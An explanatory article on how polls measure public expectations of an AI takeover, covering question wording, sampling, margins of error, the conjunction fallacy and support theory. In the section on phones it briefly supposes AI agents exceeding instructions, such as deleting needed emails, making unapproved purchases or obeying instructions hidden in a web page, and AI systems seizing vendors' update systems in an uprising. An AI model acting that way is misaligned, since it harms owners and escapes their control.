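# What the public expects of an AI takeover, and how the wording of the question shapes the answer

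## What a question about an AI takeover measures

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control that people cannot take back, over anything from one person's devices to a whole society. Pollsters have mostly asked the public about an extreme case, the end of humanity. On 3 April 2023 the online polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults in the United States how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not at all concerned and 13% not sure. The first two add up to 46%, which is the headline figure, the single percentage people use to report a poll.

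YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2026, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. It helps to examine each part of the original question before interpreting these numbers.

### What went into the 46%

The population was US adults. For a follow-up poll a few days later, YouGov interviewed 1,000 US adult citizens, a group it notes overlaps heavily but not entirely with US adults. That difference is probably harmless here. A mismatch would matter more if a pollster interviewed only registered voters, or only people with jobs, and a newspaper reported the results as the views of "Americans".

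The event is human extinction caused by AI, by any route. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count, even though no machine had taken control of anything.

The question sets no time limit, so a person who fears a takeover in the 2030s and a person who has the year 3000 in mind can choose the same answer. YouGov's follow-up poll did include time limits, but for human extinction from any cause. In that poll, 18% thought extinction at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% within the next millennium. Leaving out a date can therefore make a very large difference, at least when the question is about likelihood.

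Respondents answer on a scale of how worried they are. Some will take "how concerned" to mean "given how likely you think this is, how much does it trouble you?" Others will take it to mean "how bad would this be?", to which the only reasonable answer is "very". YouGov cannot tell from the answers which reading a respondent used.

The headline figure also depends on how the answers are added up. The same interviews could be reported, without falsehood, as 19% if only the very concerned are counted or as about 53% if the people who were not sure are left out.

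### Expecting, worrying, ranking and wanting a policy

Reports on these polls tend not to distinguish between expecting an event, worrying about it, ranking it against other problems, and wanting the government to do something about it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

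YouGov's follow-up poll allows a direct comparison of the first two, because respondents rated nine possible causes of human extinction for both likelihood and concern. For AI the two figures nearly coincide, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned, though the same people did not necessarily give both answers. For "an act of God", 62% thought it at least somewhat likely and only 42% were concerned about it. That 20-point gap suggests that the two questions measure different things. Perhaps some believers would welcome the event, but YouGov did not publish respondents' reasons.

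The results differ more when polls rank AI against other threats. AI came fifth of the nine causes by concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Two polls from the summer of 2025 show the difference more clearly. In late June, YouGov (2025) found 43% very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in mid-August, when respondents could pick up to three causes of human extinction as the most likely, only 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war. These findings are compatible, since someone can worry about AI and still think three other causes are more likely. Both rankings, though, only compare AI with other ways humanity could end. They don't measure whether people care more about AI than about rents or hospitals, which is closer to what political reporters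 mean when they call an issue salient.

As for policy, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, while 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. So a good many people who do not expect harm on balance want more regulation anyway. The two answers also split the public along different lines:

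| Group | Expect a negative impact | Say government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| People who had not used AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 63% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 5 points in their expectations and by 22 points in their support for regulation. The gaps by use of AI are 25 points in expectations and 8 points in support for regulation. A researcher who used support for regulation to measure fear would conclude that Democrats are far more frightened than Republicans, although on these numbers they are only slightly more pessimistic.

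People can also worry about AI without supporting the strictest policies. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but very few want AI stopped completely.

The cleanest remedy is to ask the same people separate questions. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) did this eleven days after YouGov's first poll. It asked 2,444 US adults about their worry over AI's negative effects, the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, the most likely threats to human existence, and a pause in AI research.

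### Events that people might call a takeover

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to act on its owner's behalf. If an agent on a phone sent a message or moved money without the owner's approval, someone describing the incident might well say that the AI had taken over the phone. Under the definition above, it would be a takeover only if the owner could not regain control, and the owner can usually delete the app.

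Further along the range, people lose control of systems that others depend on. For example, the operators of a power grid or payment network cannot override the software or switch it off without wrecking the service. Further still, AI systems have that kind of control over a whole society, including its police, army and food supply, and no election or court can reverse it.

Extinction usually comes last on this scale, but it is a different kind of event from losing control. Humanity could lose control permanently and live on, possibly in some comfort. It could also die out through a weapon that people made with AI's help, with people in charge until the end. Someone who expects humanity to lose control but survive should tell YouGov that they are unconcerned about the end of the human race, and they would then count as unworried in a news story about AI takeover.

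Pollsters ask about different points on this range in different surveys. The CBS News question covers harm from AI acting on its own, even if that harm is neither permanent nor fatal. The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, which humanity might still survive.

### Who answered, and how exact the figure is

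In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as in a draw from a list of addresses. The Annenberg survey used an online panel that its researchers had recruited this way. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members sign up on its website and earn rewards for answering. Nobody knows a given American's chance of being in that panel. Gallup, another polling company, warns that opt-in panels leave out some parts of the population entirely, in ways that are hard to define or measure.

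Pollsters try to correct the mismatch by weighting responses. If people under 30 make up a fifth of adults but only a tenth of respondents, each of them counts double. YouGov weights its results to the profile of all adults, including those without internet access. In its August 2025 poll, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 98 times as much as the least. YouGov's follow-up poll of 2023 also used sample matching, in which the company draws a random sample from census data and then looks for panel members who resemble the people in it. Researchers who work with such panels generally agree that significant biases exist, according to the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US professional body for pollsters. Weighting can correct the age mix, but it can't do much if people who join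 survey websites think differently about AI from people who don't.

The margin of error is the usual measure of how far a sample may stray from the population by luck alone. At the customary 95% level the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{d}$$

Here *p* is the share giving the answer (pollsters use 0.5, which gives the widest margin), *n* is the number of respondents, and *d* is the design effect, which accounts for the precision lost through weighting and the sample design. Annenberg had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. Without the design effect, the margin is 2.70 percentage points. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, gives 3.49, close to the 3.48 that Annenberg published. If Annenberg repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 samples would give a result within that distance of the one it would get by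 interviewing everyone.

On 20 November 2023 YouGov put its extinction question to 1,989 adults, and 43% were concerned, three points fewer than in April. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Here that is 2.3 points with no adjustment for weighting, or about 3.0 with an adjustment like that of YouGov's August 2025 poll. Rounding in the published shares could also have added or removed up to a point, so the drop is very weak evidence that concern fell.

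Strictly, the margin-of-error formula applies only to probability samples. Gary Langer, who runs a polling firm, made this point in a talk at the AAPOR conference, quoting the association's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading" (Langer, 2026). Some pollsters instead give a "credibility interval", which depends on a statistical model, and AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) cautions readers against treating the two as equivalent. The ± beside an opt-in poll is best read as the minimum error. Even in a perfect probability sample, the margin does not include errors caused by the question's wording.

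When respondents answer in percentages, pollsters must choose how to calculate a typical answer, and the choice matters more than usual when the event is frightening. Say five people put the chance of an AI takeover at 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 21.4%, because one very worried person raises it. Both are correct, but only the median is close to what people near the middle of the group believe.

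### Three ways to change a question

Researchers measure the effect of wording with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Random assignment means the groups should otherwise be alike. Even in an opt-in panel, where the level of support may be wrong for the country, the comparison between groups is still fair for the people who took part.

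YouGov tested the effect of wording in its follow-up poll about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. An open letter had just called for the pause, and YouGov's first poll had mentioned the letter's thousand or so signatories and their fears before asking for a view. In the follow-up, one group got that wording again, a second got only the proposal, and a third got the letter plus the critics' reply. Support was 61%, 57% and 60% respectively. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect here, which is reasonable, but the experiment could have missed an effect of 5 points. With 1,000 people split into three groups of roughly 333, the margin of error on the difference between two groups was over 7 points even before weighting. Support among people who read the same wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a difference twice the widest gap within the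 experiment. By the second poll, the letter was older news and the question came later in the questionnaire, so timing or order may explain the difference.

In that experiment, YouGov described the same pause in three ways. A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from the description alone.

A change in wording changes the event itself if some outcome would count under one wording but not the other. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the chance that "a technology", rather than AI, would end the human race, and 41% were concerned (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on*). Extinction by nuclear weapons would count as technology but not as AI, so people may reasonably answer the two questions differently. Because technology includes AI, concern about technology should be at least as high, yet 41% is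 slightly below the 43% for AI in June 2025. Those were separate polls and the gap is within the margin, but the 2023 follow-up found the same pattern within one sample, with 43% concerned about human extinction in general and 46% about extinction by AI. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event likelier than a broader one that contains it. The label fits only loosely because the answers were about concern, not likelihood, but naming a cause does seem to have raised the worry.

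Third, a pollster can keep the event and its description but change the answer scale. Asking how likely people think the event is, instead of how worried they are, also changes what the poll measures, as the act of God example showed. A change of answer format has shifted estimates about 750,000-fold, even though switching from percentages to odds of 1 in X should make no difference, since 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number.

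Outside experiments, pollsters rarely change only one thing between polls. Between its two polls of April 2023, YouGov changed the order of the questions, listed eight other causes of extinction beside AI, switched from polling adults to polling adult citizens, and asked about concern only if people had not called extinction by AI impossible (10% had). The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls. This is mildly reassuring about the first poll, but individual changes may still have affected the answers, because one may have raised concern while another lowered it.

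## Finding out what people picture, from film robots to their own phones

Someone who tells a pollster that AI will take over may be picturing a robot from a film or the assistant that a recent update added to their phone. The headline figure is the same either way, so it makes sense to find out what people picture before asking how likely they think a takeover is.

Researchers mainly study what people picture through open-ended questions, interviews with follow-up questions, and lists of products that people sort into AI and not AI. All three methods can suggest ideas to people that then appear in their answers. Asking what "AI taking over" brings to mind already suggests that AI takes things over. An interviewer who follows up with a question about losing control will hear more about it, and including robots in a product list reminds people of robots.

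### Asking people to describe AI

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 members of a British online panel. They asked everyone who had heard of AI, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?", and showed them a definition only afterwards. The definition mentions speech recognition and translation, so fewer people would probably have described robots if they had seen it first.

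Of the 622 people who answered, 42% described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed anxiety, sometimes in a single word such as "creepy". One person wrote, "feel we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of them naming *The Terminator*. People rarely say where an image came from, so this low count is weak evidence about whether films led people to picture robots.

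The 25% leaves out people who had not heard of AI and the roughly one third of those who had but gave no description, so the robot answers come from about 14% of the whole sample. The questionnaire had also primed people, since its first question asked which of nine devices they owned and its second offered "technology scares me" as a possible answer.

Robots are less prominent in a much larger American collection. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Respondents completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". A program grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant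 (8%) and a robot (8%, including references to *The Terminator*). Only 1% compared AI to a god, and 2% to a living thing that grows, possibly beyond human control. Comparisons to robots, friends and teachers became more common over the period, while comparisons to computers became less common.

The question was about how AI works, so a person convinced that AI will end humanity could still have answered "a search engine". The wording also required a comparison, which probably produced more answers like "a genie" or "a dog" than a request for a description would have. The study is good evidence of what people think AI is like to use, but it only weakly shows what they think AI will do.

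Asking for reasons gets closer to that. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Its chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* gives the main reasons of the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high. Among them, the most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), concern about people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime or other misuse (11%). Since 17% of 57% is just under 10%, about one US adult in ten gave control as the main reason.

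Even that tenth is not the share of people who expect machines to rebel. The man Pew Research Center quotes under this heading wrote that society will be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried that governments would fail to keep up with the technology, but the same category could also include someone who expects the technology to disobey. Sorting answers into categories after the interview can also obscure what people pictured.

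### Scenarios from fiction and from researchers

A survey can show people a picture instead of waiting for them to describe one, and fiction is an obvious source. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorts what they imagine into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for ease, a life free of work, and fear obsolescence, when nobody needs them any more. They hope for dominance, or power over others, and fear an uprising, when the AI turns on its owners. The other pairs are gratification and alienation (AI satisfies our desires so well that people become redundant to one another) and immortality and inhumanity (we live much longer but lose our identity). Control links each hope to its fear, so an army of intelligent weapons, for example, protects a country only while the country controls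 it.

Two of the fears could be called an AI takeover. In an uprising, AI takes control from people by force, while in obsolescence, people hand over one job after another until few are left. Someone who says "AI is taking over" at work usually means something like obsolescence.

The British survey turned each hope and fear into a single sentence and showed people all eight in random order:

| Scenario | What the sentence said might happen | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
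|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
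| Alienation | We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | AI transforms medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People answered on ten-point scales. "Concerned" means the three points nearest the concerned end of a scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means the top three points on the likelihood scale. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought four of the scenarios likely, but no scenario reached 50% when only those top three points are counted.

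For the uprising result, respondents read the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Someone who had just lost to a chess program could give that the highest rating, so the result doesn't show that 30% of Britons foresaw a revolt, though I expect many readers to take it that way. The researchers acknowledge a different fault in the obsolescence sentence, which combined jobs with relationships and so overlapped with alienation.

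Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, asked the Swedish public about a more exact event. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Asked whether AI will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", 34% said yes. Those people then chose a date. With those who said it would never happen included in the total, 9.5% expected it within ten years and 11% expected it in more than 20 years. By comparison, 83% expected major medical advances and 41% expected a very large rise in unemployment.

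Only 28% expected computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. This is odd, because a machine that outdoes people at everything should be able to do their jobs. Perhaps respondents picture a superintelligence as a brilliant mind inside a computer, out of control but unable to do physical work such as plumbing. Or perhaps they agree more readily with the more dramatic sentence. Respondents were given the scenarios and didn't describe what they pictured, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

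The researchers also ran a latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. It found three groups:

- Optimists (47% of respondents) mostly expected medical advances and better living standards, and 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Ambivalent people (42%) also expected medical advances, but 65% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and about 70% expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy.
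- Sceptics (11%) expected little from AI, good or bad.

Judging by the group sizes, about four in five of those who expected machines beyond human control were in the ambivalent group, so their answer may reflect general gloom about AI as much as any particular picture of a takeover. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by judgement, since one of their two statistical criteria favoured four.

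### Asking what they had in mind

Interviews can show what people pictured when they answered a poll question. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* describes an attempt to find this out from 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. The firm repeated a question from the polling company Ipsos, on whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", then had an AI interviewer ask people what they had pictured. Most had thought of chatbots and similar tools. Others had thought of voice assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

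The larger difference was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered society. In the first group, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

This source is weaker than the academic surveys because it is the firm's own blog post and includes no interview script or rules for sorting the answers. The firm calls its overall result familiar, but 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, while Ipsos had found an almost even split. The firm also claims that what people pictured "determined entirely" how they answered. But people explained their answers afterwards, and someone who had already disagreed may have cited job losses to justify it. The firm could have tested its claim by asking a random half of respondents to think about society before answering. The technique is still worth copying,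 because asking people what they had in mind takes only one extra question.

YouGov also had an AI interviewer hold 1,263 conversations with UK adults in April 2026. Misuse and online harms came up in 32% of them, safety and catastrophic risk in 26%, and privacy and surveillance in 18%. The participants chose to talk to an AI interviewer, and YouGov does not present them as representative of the country. The opening message asked them to imagine addressing the heads of the biggest AI companies and suggested they might mention what they would like AI to do for them. This may partly explain why 53% talked about productivity.

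Follow-up questions can also inflate how often people mention a subject. YouGov counted 1,964 mentions of catastrophic risk, about six for each person who raised it. Some of those people were no doubt very worried, but others may have mentioned it once in passing and then answered several questions about it. The category includes military use as well as loss of human control, so the 26% is too broad to measure fears of a takeover.

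### Sorting products into AI and not AI

Lists are better at showing which objects people include when they hear a word. In an experiment published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe divided 2,000 US adults at random into four groups and showed them the same ten products. One group ticked those that use AI. The others ticked those that use automation, machine learning or robotics. GovAI's *Appendix B*, from the research centre that published the study, gives the results, including these:

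| Product | Uses AI | Uses robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 60% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 36% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 68% |
| Google Search | 36% | 22% |

The choice of term made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten products, all except social robots, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Changing "AI takeover" to "robot takeover" in a poll may therefore lead some people to picture a robotic factory arm instead of a smart speaker.

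However, an unticked box could mean that someone rejected the product or skipped it. Almost a third of the people in the robotics group did not tick industrial robots, even though the name contains the word "robots". GovAI found that people whose completion times suggested inattention ticked fewer items. Asking for a yes or no on each product would separate rejections from skipped items.

Asking about a list of products can also show how much a general question misses. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 US adults from late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI product in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counted as AI, including weather apps and streaming services. Of those who said they had not used AI, 35% had used a voice assistant. The 99% figure depends on Gallup's definition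 of AI, and not everyone would count weather apps. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* does something similar with a quiz on six everyday uses of AI. Such a list is a poor lead-in to a takeover question, because people will have just read that AI is already in many of the products they use.

### Five ways for AI to take over a phone

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticizes research for typically treating AI as a single entity instead of examining specific uses. This matters for phones, because a person who says that AI will take over their phone could mean at least five things. The general surveys above offer only indirect evidence about each, because they show which worries people bring up about AI but don't measure how many phone owners expect any of these events.

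In its mildest sense, an "AI takeover" means that AI features arrive on a phone without the owner's consent. For example, an update adds an assistant and reassigns an existing button to open it. Slashdot's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a second-hand summary of Pew's 2025 survey, reports that a majority want more control over how AI is used in their lives. That is consistent with this complaint, but equally consistent with an objection to AI in hiring. Phone makers can generally add features through system updates and switch them on by default. Owners can turn many of them off but can't always delete them.

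Other people mean that their phone listens to them and tracks them. The 18% who raised privacy in YouGov's interviews come closest to this view, although that theme also includes leaks and hacking. The worry is older than today's chatbots. GovAI reports that Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey put the chance that AI surveillance would affect large numbers of people in the country at 69% on average, compared with 55% for the failure of a critical AI system. Phone apps now normally need permission to use the microphone or location. A voice assistant that responds to a spoken phrase has to keep listening for it, and sometimes activates by mistake. Many owners grant permissions without much thought, so much of the tracking happens with their formal consent.

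Criminals can also use AI to break into people's devices. Misuse was a more common theme than catastrophe in YouGov's interviews, and 11% of the Americans who told Pew that AI's risks were high gave misuse as their main reason. The people quoted by YouGov and Pew talk about faked voices and stolen identities. A fraudster can deceive a parent by imitating their child's voice without breaking into the parent's phone, so a survey would have to ask about break-ins separately. Intruders can get around a device's permission system through a stolen password, a flaw in the software or an owner who approves the wrong request, and AI can help with any of these.

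An AI agent might also exceed its instructions, for example by deleting emails its owner needed when asked to tidy an inbox. Pew's 17% for control could include people with this fear, but the category is too broad to tell how many. An agent can act only through the apps, files and accounts it has access to, and developers often make it ask before it pays for something or sends a message. But owners can often relax those checks, and an agent can make mistakes within its permissions. It can also follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page. Researchers need a rule for classifying such cases, perhaps based on whom the respondent blames, especially because pollsters also ask people to choose between human misuse and AI acting on its own.

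Finally, some people may imagine their devices joining a general uprising of phones, speakers, door locks and cars against their owners. The British sentence about powerful computers and the Swedish one about uncontrollable machines come closest to this idea, but neither mentions a device. Just over half of the Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's AI group counted smart speakers and driverless cars as AI, so they at least could have had such devices in mind. An owner who lets an assistant operate the lights, the locks and sometimes the car gives it no authority over the neighbours' devices. For an uprising, AI systems would have to get past the limits on many products from competing companies, or seize the systems those companies use to send out updates.

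### The same yes from five people

Suppose that a poll asks "Will AI take over our phones?" and five imaginary respondents all say yes:

| Respondent | What they mean | Who controls the phone | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | An update gave me an assistant I never asked for | Ana, within limits set by the manufacturer | Switching the feature off |
| Ben | It listens to me and chooses my adverts | Ben, while a company watches him | Withdrawing the app's permissions |
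| Carol | Criminals will use AI to get into my banking app | A criminal | Resetting the phone and passwords, with help from the bank |
| Dev | My agent will buy things I didn't approve | The agent, until Dev notices | Disconnecting it, though the money may be gone |
| Ella | All our devices will turn on us together | AI systems | Nothing people can do |

The poll results would show that all five expect AI to take over phones, though only Ella expects a takeover in the strict sense. Ana thinks AI has already taken over, so if the next question asks for a date, she will give this year and make the typical date earlier. If her phone's manufacturer removes the assistant, she may change her answer to no, and the poll will seem to show that fear of AI has fallen, although Ella is as frightened as before.

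A pollster could find out what people picture by asking, right after they answer yes or no, "What were you thinking of when you answered?" People would reply in their own words, then pick as many as they like from a list of the five meanings and "something else". To check whether the list influences the replies, the pollster could show it to a random half of the sample before the first question. If that half mentions the uprising in their own words more often than chance would explain, the list prompted some of those mentions.

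## Choosing the event: vivid scenes and precise definitions

Even if the pollster asks only about Ella's meaning, in which the devices turn on their owners, he or she can describe the event in two ways. A vivid question presents it as a scene or in dramatic words, such as "AI agents spread from phone to phone, lock out the owners and never give the phones back". A precise question defines it by conditions, a date and a way of checking whether it happened. For example, the pollster could ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2035, AI systems will control a million phones in one country and the telecoms regulator will have declared those phones impossible to recover.

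Psychologists have found that people often think a detailed scene is more likely than a bare statement of the same event, such as "AI takes control of our phones". They ought to think it less likely, because every detail in the scene has to come true.

### When a detail makes an event seem likelier

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Judging the combination to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. YouGov used this term when more people worried about extinction by AI than about extinction in general.

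Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average answer was 2.2% for a flood anywhere on the continent and 3.1% for the Californian one. (These are geometric means: multiply all n answers together and take the nth root, so that a few very high answers count for less.)

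That July they repeated the exercise at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated a 0.47% probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate.

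*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that each group saw only one version. Readers of the short version can't have taken it to mean a suspension *without* an invasion, because nothing they read mentioned an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite likely, and that higher probability raises the estimate for the pair. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Perhaps a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little.

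In problems about crimes, Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a motive tends to raise people's estimate of the crime's probability if the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to them unprompted. The same effect seems likely with AI takeover, because most people have no ready account of how it would happen until a pollster supplies one.

Some of this might come from a misunderstanding of the word "probable". In the best-known version of the experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. If they took "probable" to mean "fits the description", they made no mistake. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked another 60 students which of the two they would bet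 on to win $10, without mentioning probability, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. So the misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the result.

Asking people for counts instead of percentages reduces the error more. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. This method may not carry over to AI takeover, because there is only one future and so no set of cases to count.

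### Imagining the outcome

A scene also gives people something to picture, which can raise their estimates even without a conjunction. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported an experiment done just before the 1976 US presidential election. He asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, although imagining it had given them no new information about the voters.

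Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1985 that the effect can reverse. They told students about a made-up disease spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and headaches, while others read about ones that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. The latter apparently took the difficulty of picturing the illness as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

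This matters for precise questions, which tend to describe things that are hard to picture. Being locked out of a phone is easy to imagine, but "a permanent loss of human influence over political and economic institutions" is harder, like the inflamed liver. If a pollster asks people to think carefully about such an event before answering, they may give a low estimate partly because it is hard to imagine. Neither experiment was about AI, though, and people who rush through an online poll may not try to imagine anything.

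### Support theory

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler put these findings into a formula. They proposed that people judge the probability of an event by weighing the support for it, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, against the support for the alternative:

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Here *A* describes the event, *B* describes the alternative, and *s* is the support for each. Support belongs to the *description*, so two descriptions of the same event can bring different evidence to mind and get different probabilities.

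Support theory adds a rule about lists. If *A* covers two separate cases, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then naming them gives at least as much support as the general description:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Tversky and Koehler illustrated this with causes of death. One group of students gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students were given the same natural causes split into three categories, and they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

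To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a respondent's support is 2 for "AI takeover" and 8 for "no AI takeover." Her answer is 2/(2+8), or 20%. The pollster then lists ways a takeover might happen: AI agents seize people's devices (support 1), AI systems seize the power grid (1.5), or AI takes over in some other way (1). The total is 3.5, so her answer becomes 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the pollster also lists ways it might not happen (engineers catch the fault, governments step in, AI never becomes capable enough), her support for no takeover might rise from 8 to 14. Her answer would then return to 3.5/17.5, or 20%.

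Surveys about AI risk often list the dangers, but much less often the ways things could turn out fine. A pollster who wants a fair estimate should list both or neither.

Support theory doesn't establish which answer is right. The plain question could just as well deflate people's fears, although the usual reading is that vivid questions inflate them. A student who had forgotten about Californian earthquakes should have raised her estimate for North American floods once someone reminded her. In that case the 2.2% was too low, and the 3.1% wasn't necessarily an overestimate.

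### Catching the effect in a story about phones

Take the scene from the start of this section and give each step a probability. An AI agent spreads to many phones (0.3). If it has spread, it cuts off their owners (0.5). If it has cut them off, it holds on to control despite everything people try (0.4). The probability of the whole story is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06$$

or 6%. The chance that AI takes over phones *by any route* can't be lower than that, because the story is one of the routes. It could be much higher. A malicious update might do the job without anything spreading from phone to phone, so a forecaster who multiplies the steps of one story and calls the result the chance of a takeover has made the opposite mistake.

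To test whether the story affects people's answers, the pollster can split the sample at random, ask one half how likely the story is, and ask the other half how likely a takeover of phones is by any route. Suppose the typical answer is 12% for the story and 5% for any route. Because the split was random, the two halves should believe much the same things, but no consistent set of beliefs gives both numbers, since the story is one of the possible routes. The 7-point gap must come from the wording, or from chance if the sample is small. The inconsistency is larger than 7 points if people think other routes are possible, because the answer for any route should then be higher than the answer for the story.

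The test can miss cases where the story inflates people's estimates. If people give the story a 4% chance and a takeover by any route a 6% chance, they haven't broken the rule, but the story may still have raised their first estimate from 1% to 4%.

A second check is to ask the same people about both the story and its steps. If someone gives the story a 20% chance but gives its steps 30%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 6%, her answers contradict each other by 14 points. The story has to come first in the questionnaire, because people who have just gone through the steps may notice the problem and correct their answer.

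### Every task, or every occupation

The best-known results on how question wording affects answers about AI come from surveys of researchers, not the public. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

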